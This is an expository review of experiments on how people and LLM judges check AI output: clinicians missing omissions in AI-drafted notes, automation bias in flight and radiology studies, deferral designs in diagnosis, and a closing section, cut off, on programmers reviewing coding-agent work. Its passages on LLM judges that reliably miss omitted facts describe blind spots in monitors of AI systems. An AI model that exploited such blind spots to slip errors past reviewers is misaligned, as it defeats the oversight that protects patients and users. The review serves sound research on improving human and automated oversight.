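Evaluators who saw the AI's reasons followed its recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations, but their decisions were no better. The reasons made the advice more convincing without helping evaluators tell when to take it. When the choice is between passing and rejecting a proposal, switching to the AI's answer corrects a mistake if the AI is right and introduces one if it is wrong. If, for example, reasons lead evaluators to change 20 decisions to match the AI and overall quality stays the same, about 10 of those changes must be improvements and about 10 must be mistakes.

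There is some doubt about how well the evaluators with reasons did. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), citing a 2026 paper by Lane and colleagues, reports the team's findings differently. It says that people made better decisions with black-box recommendations than they did alone, but not when the same recommendations came with written reasons. If this account is more accurate, adding reasons may have removed some of the AI's benefit. *Innovating with Generative AI* recommends leaving reasons out of screening. In both accounts, reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved.

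The strong influence on rejections is a concern because a programme can see which of the ventures it supports fail, but usually never learns how the rejected ones would have done. Lane and colleagues report some evidence that written reasons may increase the rejection of unconventional proposals with high potential. *Innovating with Generative AI* points out that an AI trained on a panel's past decisions could also repeat that panel's prejudices. Evaluators who agreed with the AI would then appear to confirm them.

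### People who overrate their own evidence

Reviewers can also give an AI's prediction too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) ran an online experiment with financial incentives in which people judged whether statements from a database with known answers were true. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, gave the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these probabilities so that, for example, statements rated 90% likely were true about 90% of the time.

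When the AI was confident, people who saw its prediction would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues call this under-response. People might under-respond because they distrust the AI or because they overrate their own knowledge, and these two causes are hard to tell apart.

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, which is odds of 9 to 1. A reviewer has separate evidence that justifies odds of 3 to 1 against it. The combined odds are 9 to 3, or a 75% chance that the statement is true, so the reviewer should accept it. A reviewer who treats their own evidence as 12 to 1 against the statement gets 9 to 12, or 43%, and wrongly rejects it. A reviewer who judges their own evidence correctly but treats the AI's 9 to 1 as only 2 to 1 gets 2 to 3, or 40%, and also wrongly rejects it.

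Agarwal and colleagues separated the two causes by comparing people's probability judgments with and without the AI's prediction. They found that almost all of the under-response came from people's overconfidence in their own evidence, and that people gave the AI's predictions about the right weight. An earlier study by Agarwal and others found instead that people had too little confidence in the AI, so the cause may vary between settings. The newer result is consistent with the logic experiment by Gaole He and colleagues, in which people who overestimated their own scores relied less on the AI.

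The cause of the mistake affects what a reviewer should be told. If the reviewer already gives the AI's prediction the right weight, more information about the AI's accuracy will not correct the mistake. Feedback on how often the reviewer's own judgments are right is more likely to help. Errors in combining the two kinds of evidence accounted for at least 7.7% of people's wrong answers. Many of the others may have come from a lack of good evidence.

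People also made less effort when the AI was confident, which resembles automation bias, yet they gave too much weight to their own evidence. A reviewer can therefore search too little because of the AI and still follow it too rarely. In this experiment, the reduced effort only slightly lowered the quality of people's own evidence, and seeing the AI's prediction still made them more accurate than having no help.

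These findings are compatible with the overreliance that Jain and colleagues measured. Agarwal and colleagues found that people under-responded to the AI when it was confident and usually right, while Jain and colleagues studied sentences on which the AI was unsure and often wrong. The displays also differed, because a probability gives people no argument that could persuade them. Both errors can also occur in the same group. The people who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts misjudged about 14% of the sentences it got right and about 55% of those it got wrong.

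Agarwal and colleagues found that showing people an AI's uncertain prediction added almost nothing to their accuracy, which makes sense because a calibrated prediction of 55% is little better than a coin toss. The quotes in the DeepMind experiment did help on uncertain cases, at least until people had more practice. An AI that can't judge a claim reliably may still have found a page that lets a person do so.

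How often people will be needed for such cases depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though a much smaller share than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI classify everything. The estimate is based on the earlier participants' accuracy and applies to statements with known answers, so it provides little evidence about screening proposals, where the right decision may never become known.

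## Physicians checking AI drafts that leave something out

Unlike the fact-checkers in the Google DeepMind experiment, who started with a sentence and looked for evidence about it, a physician who checks an AI summary for omissions has no sentence to start from. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) includes two comments from physicians at UC San Diego Health that show the difference. One physician noticed that a summary called a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) moderate when the cardiology note called it severe. Anyone who doubted the word "moderate" could have searched the chart for "stenosis" and found the mistake. The other comment was about a summary that didn't mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, and nothing in that summary would have led a reader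 to search for "transplant".

Checking for omissions is also more work than checking for false statements. To find false statements, a reviewer can look up each claim in the summary. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that there is no fixed set of claims to verify for omissions. The reviewer has to read the record, decide which facts matter, and see whether the summary covers them. The 5,000 hospital admissions that Lin and colleagues used contain 2.9 million sentences of notes, or about 580 per admission. To check a 20-sentence summary of such an admission, a reviewer would look up 20 sentences for false statements but read 580 for omissions.

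### How often AI notes leave things out

In a study by Kahl and colleagues, ten physicians wrote comments on 147 AI summaries of patient charts. Of these comments, 46 mentioned missing information and only 5 mentioned hallucinations (statements the record does not support). These counts exclude anything the physicians chose not to mention and any omissions they didn't notice. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023, an old model that could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) at a time, and physicians complained about this limit in 27 comments. But the limit doesn't explain every gap, because the missing transplant assessment was in one of the notes that the tool had summarised.

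Published rates vary widely. Kahl and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 AI summaries of emergency visits, of which 47% left out something clinically relevant, and another of 450 clinical notes with an omission rate of 3.45%. Such figures can be closer than they look if one is a share of documents and the other a share of sentences. If each sentence of a note had a 3.45% chance of involving an omission, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in an 18-sentence note would be

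1 − (1 − 0.0345)¹⁸ ≈ 47%

The rate also depends on who decides what should have been included. Lin and colleagues used software to flag 250 sentences from hospital records as missing from 25 AI summaries, then showed them to two physicians. At least one physician confirmed 141 as meaningful omissions, or 5.6 per summary, but both confirmed only 71.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite three audits of AI scribes, programs that draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in those audits. In the researchers' own companion study of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, reviewers found something to report in 27.8% to 96.5% of the notes, depending on their instructions.

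Doctors also leave facts out of their notes. Fox and colleagues used AI models to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good note can be brief, but the finding means that a high omission rate alone doesn't show that AI notes are worse than human ones.

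### Twenty physicians and four flawed replies

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to test whether physicians notice such flaws. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts were flawed.

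Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the flaws:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

For each of the four flawed drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the flaw. Only five noticed the problem in the reply about the child, and about seven must have caught each of the other three, since the average physician missed about two-thirds of the flawed drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one flawed reply.

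Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each flaw, so at least four must have edited each draft and still left the flaw in. A clinic that treated edits as a sign of careful review would have been wrong about these physicians.

Afterwards, 15 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 18 that they were trustworthy and 14 that they were accurate. Only one physician had sent no flawed replies, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent at least one. Their answers had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no seeded flaw. But the physicians rated the drafts as a whole, so the ratings can't show whether they felt less sure about the flawed ones.

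Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. Medical Economics also lists automation bias, burnout and the tendency to overlook other diagnoses when the AI's answer seems plausible. The simulation can't separate these causes. It also can't show how many misses the AI caused, because all 20 physicians worked from drafts. In the prescribing experiment described earlier, students missed about half of the unsafe medicines even without alerts. Some of the physicians might likewise have missed the child's condition if they had written their own replies.

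### Are gaps harder for people to notice?

Fox and colleagues cite this simulation as evidence that people catch omissions and false statements at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The medicine name and the vaccine advice were false statements, and the blood clot and the child's condition were omissions. By the approximate counts above, physicians caught 14 of 40 false statements (35%) and 12 of 40 omissions (30%). If the 80 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would range from omissions being caught 16 percentage points more often to false statements being caught 26 points more often. The simulation is compatible with equal rates, but also with a large difference in either direction.

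Recruiting more physicians would narrow this interval, but the more basic problem is that there were only two flaws of each kind. If the four flaws differed in difficulty for reasons unrelated to their kind, the two omissions would be the two hardest flaws one time in six by chance. Even that result would be weak evidence about omissions in general.

The omissions also differed from a fact dropped from a summary, which a physician might have to search a long record to find. These physicians already had the patients' messages, and they needed to think of the right illness to realise that a child might have a diabetic emergency. The draft suggested another illness, so it resembled a wrong diagnostic suggestion, which other researchers have tested on clinicians directly.

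Clinicians have also been tested on other tasks. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, found that clinicians reviewing AI summaries without help from software identified 50.4% of omissions. Fox and colleagues consider this an optimistic upper bound, because the clinicians had the source alongside the summary. They also cite a study by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists caught 42% to 92% of words missing from radiology reports, averaging 61.8%. That task is easier, because a missing word can make its sentence visibly incomplete.

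For false statements, Fox and colleagues cite two physicians who were right 81% and 69% of the time about whether a clinical text contained an error. These accuracy figures include error-free texts, so they can't be compared with a catch rate.

None of these studies tested the same reviewers on omissions and false statements that were otherwise alike. A fairer test would use many facts and, for each one, randomly assign reviewers to a draft that omits it or one that gets it wrong. For example, one draft could omit a patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic, and the other could list it as an allergy to penicillin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 30% and 40%, researchers would need about 350 independent decisions of each kind, but the simulation had 40.

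### AI judges and the missing sentence

Fox and colleagues made a larger comparison using "LLM judges" as the reviewers. These are language models that read the transcript of a consultation and the resulting note, then report problems. Companies use them because people can't check every note. The researchers built 495 pairs of notes, each with a complete note and a copy containing one error. They removed a fact from 293 of the copies and added or altered one in the other 202.

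Their main measure, paired discrimination, is

(pairs in which the flawed note scores lower + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is the score of a judge that can't tell the notes apart. The facts in the two groups were not matched. The researchers had also built all the pairs with added or altered content at an earlier stage, but the gap widened slightly when they excluded the omission pairs built at that stage, so the difference in construction probably doesn't explain the gap.

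In normal use, a judge sees one note and has no complete copy to compare it with. The table shows how two of the judges did on single notes. The last two columns give each judge's sensitivity (*d′*) and criterion (*c*), calculated with the signal detection formulas given earlier.

| What the judge had to check | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged | *d′* | *c* |
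|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 9.6% | 8.9% | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% | 0.23 | 0.36 |

The instruction to check for completeness mostly made the judge flag more notes of both kinds. The accuracy-only judge had no such trouble with added or altered content, flagging 84% of those notes (a *d′* of about 2.3).

These judges could not reason before answering, so AI can do better than these figures. On a smaller set of notes, a large reasoning budget raised one judge's paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A judge built on Google's Gemini flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and only 2% of complete notes. But this judge also did much better on added or altered content (0.96) than on omissions (0.68).

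### A list of facts to look for

Fox and colleagues argue that a judge asked "is anything missing?" has nothing to check. They propose listing the facts in the transcript before looking at the note, then checking the note for each one. In the fullest version, the AI also removes duplicated or unsupported facts, grades the rest by importance, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that her left shin has been red and hot for three days. She has no fever, the antibiotic clindamycin once gave her a severe rash, and she is going on holiday next month. The doctor prescribes a different antibiotic, flucloxacillin, for seven days. The AI drafts this note: "Three days of redness and heat over left shin. No fever. Likely skin infection. Flucloxacillin for seven days."

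| Fact from the conversation | Importance | In the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Left shin red and hot for three days | Critical | Yes |
| No fever | Supporting | Yes |
| Severe rash from clindamycin | Critical | No |
| Flucloxacillin for seven days | Critical | Yes |
| Holiday next month | Peripheral | No |

Every statement in the draft agrees with the conversation, so a reviewer who checked each one would approve the draft. The list gives the reviewer a specific question in place of an open one. Anyone can check in seconds whether the draft records the reaction to clindamycin. The draft also leaves out the holiday, but that isn't flagged because it doesn't matter.

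With this method, the AI flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. It flagged 39.7% of the notes that lacked a critical fact. A cheaper method used a single prompt that told the model to list and check the facts and let it reason. It flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones, but it produced only a score, so a reviewer would still have to find what was missing.

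Both methods therefore missed most omissions. They did worst when the removed fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. The full method flagged none of these 57 notes and the single prompt flagged four. These misses are less serious than the others because a physician who read the whole note could still find the fact.

When an AI judge was given a list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. It reached 0.79 when the judge had to give a separate verdict on each fact. One missing fact out of about 38 hardly changes an overall impression of a note. If people behave similarly, a list on which reviewers have to mark each fact as present or absent would help more than a list beside a single approval button.

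A list can also be incomplete. In a test on consultations that the researchers wrote, the AI recovered 646 of the 650 facts that the human authors had recorded, but real notes were harder to judge. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the full method flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those with no known problem. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier review missed. The method was also poor at detecting false statements, so it would need a separate accuracy check.

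Fox and colleagues did this work at Composo, a company that builds AI evaluation tools, and they designed the full method themselves. The test could also favor that method, because they built the test in a similar way, listing facts from the transcripts to decide what to remove. They answer that a simpler fact-checking method with different prompts scored about as well, and that a physician agreed with their method on all ten disputed notes he reviewed. The physician didn't know which judge had said what, but he was the study's lead author. They have published the test notes and prompts, so others can check the result.

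### Help for human reviewers

Fox and colleagues did not test the list on human reviewers. The closest evidence comes from Bedi and colleagues, whose software, CARE, highlights source sentences that seem important but are missing from the summary, without asking for a verdict on each fact. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians identified 50.4% of omissions without the highlights and 60.3% with them, and the reviews took no longer. The 60.3% rises to 79.0% if omissions that only the software highlighted also count.

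The difference between 60.3% and 79.0% suggests that clinicians did not act on many of the omissions the software highlighted. They may have overlooked the highlights or disagreed that the facts belonged in the summary. Disagreement is plausible because Lin and colleagues' two physicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either one confirmed.

Highlights also save less reading when the record is long. Bedi and colleagues set CARE to highlight at least 85% of a document's omissions on average. For radiology reports, which had about eight sentences of source text, it highlighted 26% of the sentences. For one set of hospital stays, it highlighted 71 of 115 sentences, or 62%.

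Lin and colleagues limit how much physicians have to read by ranking the sentences. Their software learns from thousands of past summaries which facts clinicians usually include, then checks whether the AI summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences. On the 25 admissions that the two physicians reviewed, its top ten suggestions averaged 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system in which a language model judged importance. But because the software learns from clinicians' summaries, it is likely to miss facts that clinicians usually leave out.

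## Clinicians whose AI gives a wrong answer or none

A physician using software such as CARE, which highlights facts missing from a summary, may assume that whatever it has not highlighted is unimportant. Skitka and colleagues measured this kind of reliance on the absence of an alert in a flight experiment published in 1999, which compared people who had a monitoring aid with people who had only their instruments.

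### A monitoring aid that failed 12 times in 100

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map, which happened 100 times in all.

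For half the students, an automated aid announced these events and told them which button to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The events were therefore easy to notice, and having the aid caused the omission errors. Students also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), though the gauges or map contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

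Even so, the aid improved overall performance. The table shows the average number of correct responses, with the middle row calculated from the other two.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it. In Skitka's figures, this is true of the 12 events on which the aid failed but not of all 100 events together. The aid increased correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and reduced them by about 0.52 per event when it failed. At those rates, it would have made students perform worse overall only if it had failed on more than about one event in five.

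The students' distrust of the aid did not protect them, because they still relied on it to tell them when something had happened. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 other students. Three made no significant difference to either kind of error: adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, telling students that they must check the instructions, and giving them a partner who also watched the screen. Students who learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for students with the usual training. But this training did not significantly reduce how many unannounced events they missed. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have helped with those, since it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

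In a similar experiment, Mosier and colleagues asked professional pilots to describe their decisions afterwards, and the pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A reviewer's account of what they checked may therefore make the evidence seem more complete than it was.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on commission errors. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

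The last column of the table is a rough calculation of each group's accuracy on those 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Accuracy on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

A reader who accepted every AI suggestion would have been right on 70% of the 40 mammograms, and only the most experienced group did about that well. Inexperienced readers were more likely than the others to follow the AI when it rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

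The abstract gives no results for readings made without suggestions, so the gap of about 60 points for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from right ones. Choosing the wrong category also sometimes matters little to the patient. For example, calling a normal mammogram "benign" is an error, but either rating leads to routine screening.

Sánchez (2026) points out further limits of the experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis. The AI was simulated, its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can sway even very experienced radiologists, but it can't show how often this happens in a screening clinic.

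A smaller study of brain scans did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers did so in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, and very experienced readers in 19 both times.

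This confirms that false findings mislead inexperienced readers, but it qualifies the mammography result for experts. With only 30 readings per group, the study can't rule out a modest effect on experts. Readers could also check the AI more easily in the aneurysm task, where a mark points to one spot on one artery, than in the mammography task, where a BI-RADS category sums up a whole mammogram. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it directs attention to something a clinician can easily inspect, though no trial in the review tested this.

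The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice lowered their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. In another experiment, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training worked through six cases with a language model. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The training did not prevent the harm, but without an untrained group for comparison, we can't tell whether it reduced it.

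Dratsch has proposed several remedies, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, including showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Earlier results give some reason to doubt both. Confidence scores did not prevent overreliance in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment. Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

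Overall results can be quite different in a real screening programme, where the AI is seldom wrong. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, while standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). These averages are compatible with radiologists doing badly on the few cases where the AI errs. Skitka's students also did better overall with an aid, even though it misled them when it gave no alert.

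### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Readers can also miss cancers when the AI marks nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and the researchers had chosen cases with many AI errors. Skitka found the same kind of effect in the flight task, but these readers search images for a living.

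If a detector rarely misses a disease, clinicians can reasonably take the lack of an alert as good evidence that the patient doesn't have it. But the screen looks the same when the detector is poor.

The Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that hundreds of American hospitals used, is an example of a poor one. An independent check of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez also reviews, found that it detected only 33% of sepsis cases, correctly gave no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, and was right in 12% of its alerts. Together, these figures imply that about 6.6% of the stays involved sepsis. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a patient has sepsis when the system gives no alert:

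(0.67 × 0.066) ÷ (0.67 × 0.066 + 0.83 × 0.934) ≈ 5.4%

The silence lowers the probability only from 6.6% to 5.4%. Silence from an otherwise identical system that detected 94% of cases would lower it to about 0.5%. A clinician who sees one patient at a time cannot tell which of these systems they are using.

### "The model defers to you"

Wrong predictions mislead people, so a designer might hide the ones that are likely to be wrong and leave those decisions to the clinician, a design called selective prediction. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, combining the AI's accuracy on the cases it would keep with the accuracy of unaided people on the rest. This assumes that when the AI defers to people, they decide as they would have without it.

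*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, or severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; heart failure, treated with diuretics; and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), treated with steroids. A patient may have any combination of the three or none, so each case required three decisions.

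Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see the AI's score for every condition, and 134 to see the scores with the likely wrong ones withheld. The second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each withheld score.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Nearly all 28 were wrong, but the researchers included a few right ones because no real system could identify its errors perfectly. The table shows how clinicians did on only those 28 predictions. A false positive is an unneeded treatment, and a false negative is a needed treatment that the clinician did not give.

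| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Likely wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points and increased both unneeded treatment (false positives) and failure to treat (false negatives). Withholding those predictions returned unneeded treatment to about its level without AI, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment. Clinicians were 55% accurate on these decisions, compared with the 62% that would have been assumed in a simulation. This difference was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives was.

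Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in these patients. Leaving pneumonia untreated is more dangerous than giving antibiotics to a patient who doesn't have it, so the accuracy figure understates the importance of the false negatives.

Every clinician did the cases without AI first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the change. The comparison between the two AI groups is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to them at random. It shows that withholding wrong predictions reduced false positives but did not change false negatives. The figures also come from separate statistical models and don't fit together exactly. Error rates of 41% and 42% imply that clinicians were wrong about 41% or 42% of the time, but the overall estimate is 45%.

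### How a withheld prediction can reassure

A clinician may take a withheld prediction as a sign that the AI found nothing. Suppose that the clinician thinks a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia. An ordinary detector flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it. If it stays silent, the odds of pneumonia fall from 1 to 1 to

1 × (0.2 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 0.22

which is a probability of 18%. But if a system withholds its prediction equally often whether or not the patient has pneumonia, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%. A clinician who responds to the deferral as if it were a silent alarm will go down to 18% and may not prescribe antibiotics.

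The other scores on the screen can add to this. If the AI rates heart failure as likely and COPD as unlikely but defers on pneumonia, the clinician can already explain the breathlessness and may stop looking before considering whether the patient also has pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues suggest both explanations and call the second availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind more easily.

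The results only partly support the idea that clinicians are reassured when the AI defers. A clinician who takes deferral to mean "no" should treat fewer people, whether or not they need treatment, so false positives should fall and false negatives should rise. This happened among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose false positives fell from 36% to 28% while their false negatives rose from 31% to 41%. Among physicians, false negatives rose from 32% to 43%, but false positives also rose slightly, from 40% to 43%. Physicians seem to have become worse at telling who needed treatment, not just more reluctant to treat. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for statistical significance, and the margins of error are wide.

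Experience with AI may help. False negatives were 13 points higher with deferral than without AI among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, so their experience may not explain the difference.

Clinicians rated cases as slightly more difficult when the AI deferred (1.27 on average, against 1.17 without AI). The scale ran from 1, "not at all difficult", to 4, so the average rating was close to the bottom in every condition. If the published scale is right, clinicians found these cases easy, yet without AI they were wrong on 38% of the decisions the researchers singled out.

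People who lose access to the AI may also be less skilled than they were before they used it. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI came into routine use. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients could explain the fall. If the loss of skill is real, a simulation that uses people's accuracy from before they had AI will overestimate their accuracy when the AI defers to them.

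### "No advice available"

Deferral may also change how people treat the advice the AI does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied deferral, which they call AI abstention, in personal finance decisions such as choosing a credit card. The 455 participants gave their own answer to each of eight questions before the AI responded.

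Half the participants had an AI that advised on every question. The others read that their AI would make a recommendation when its input was judged beneficial. On two of the middle four questions, they saw only the words "No advice available". On the last two questions, everyone received sound advice to choose a different option from the one they had picked, and the researchers measured how often people switched to it.

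The effect of abstention depended on how people rated their own financial skills. Among the 115 participants who rated themselves most highly, abstention raised acceptance of the later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which was not statistically significant. Because the two changes nearly cancel out, overall acceptance was between 64% and 65% with either AI, and looking only at this average would suggest that abstention made no difference.

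Abstention seems to have kept self-rated experts willing to take the AI's advice. On questions they had initially got wrong, their acceptance of its advice fell from 57% to 41% when the AI always gave advice, but rose from 61% to 67% when it sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since people have to weigh every recommendation against their own opinion, and experts reported less effort with the abstaining AI. But they estimate that reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the effect's 15 percentage points.

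The later advice was always sound, so the experiment shows that silence can make people more receptive to advice, but not that it makes them better at choosing which advice to take.

Wolczynski and colleagues also misled participants about why the AI sometimes abstained. The instructions implied that it did so when its advice would not help, so a person could reasonably infer that their own answer was fine. In fact, the researchers had chosen those questions at random, and the AI gave the same message to people who had picked a poor option. They did this to separate the effect of abstention from the effect of better advice. In a real product, the same practice could make people more confident in their mistakes.

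### Telling reviewers what silence means

An interface should therefore show why the AI is silent, because different kinds of silence look alike. The table gives made-up examples of such messages for a system that checks for pneumonia. In a real system, the numbers would have to come from its past results with similar patients.

| Why there is no warning | What the reviewer can conclude | Possible message |
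|---|---|---|
| The system checked and found no sign | Pneumonia is less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the system misses it | "Pneumonia not detected. This system misses 1 case in 5." |
| The system withheld an unreliable prediction | Nothing, unless such patients have pneumonia unusually often or rarely | "No prediction for pneumonia. About half of such patients have it." |
| The system did not check | Nothing | "Not checked for pneumonia." |

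When an AI adviser abstains because its help would add little, its message also has to make clear whether it has looked at the person's answer, which "No advice available" does not do.

Telling clinicians in advance what a deferral means is probably not enough. Before they could continue, clinicians in the deferral group had to select the statement that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. They could reread the instructions at any time, but they still undertreated. A message that gives a probability has a better chance of working, because clinicians can start from it when deciding, but none of these experiments tested such a message.

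Asking for a decision on each condition is not enough either, since these clinicians had to rate the likelihood of all three. But they did so after seeing the AI's other scores. An interface could ask for the clinician's own rating of pneumonia before showing the scores for heart failure and COPD, so that having another diagnosis at hand could not lead the clinician to stop looking too soon. It could also withhold either all of a patient's predictions or none. This simpler form of deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions in Bondi and colleagues' earlier experiment on wildlife conservation.

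Whichever design a hospital chooses, it needs to check separately how well clinicians do on cases where the AI gave no answer. Sánchez proposes monitoring how often clinicians override AI recommendations, which would help detect when they accept wrong advice too readily. It would not detect the untreated pneumonias in this experiment, because there is no recommendation to override when the AI defers.

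## Programmers approving a coding agent's work

Passing tests are good evidence that code works only if faulty code would have failed them. Much the same applies when a clinician's monitoring system gives no alert. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers code with faults that the supplied tests could not detect, and recorded what the programmers did before handing it in.

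The researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked its work less when a task mattered little, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some realised how little they had checked only after something went wrong. One said that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". The experiment tested whether people check closely when no such error has alerted them.

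### Code that was right, silently wrong or visibly wrong

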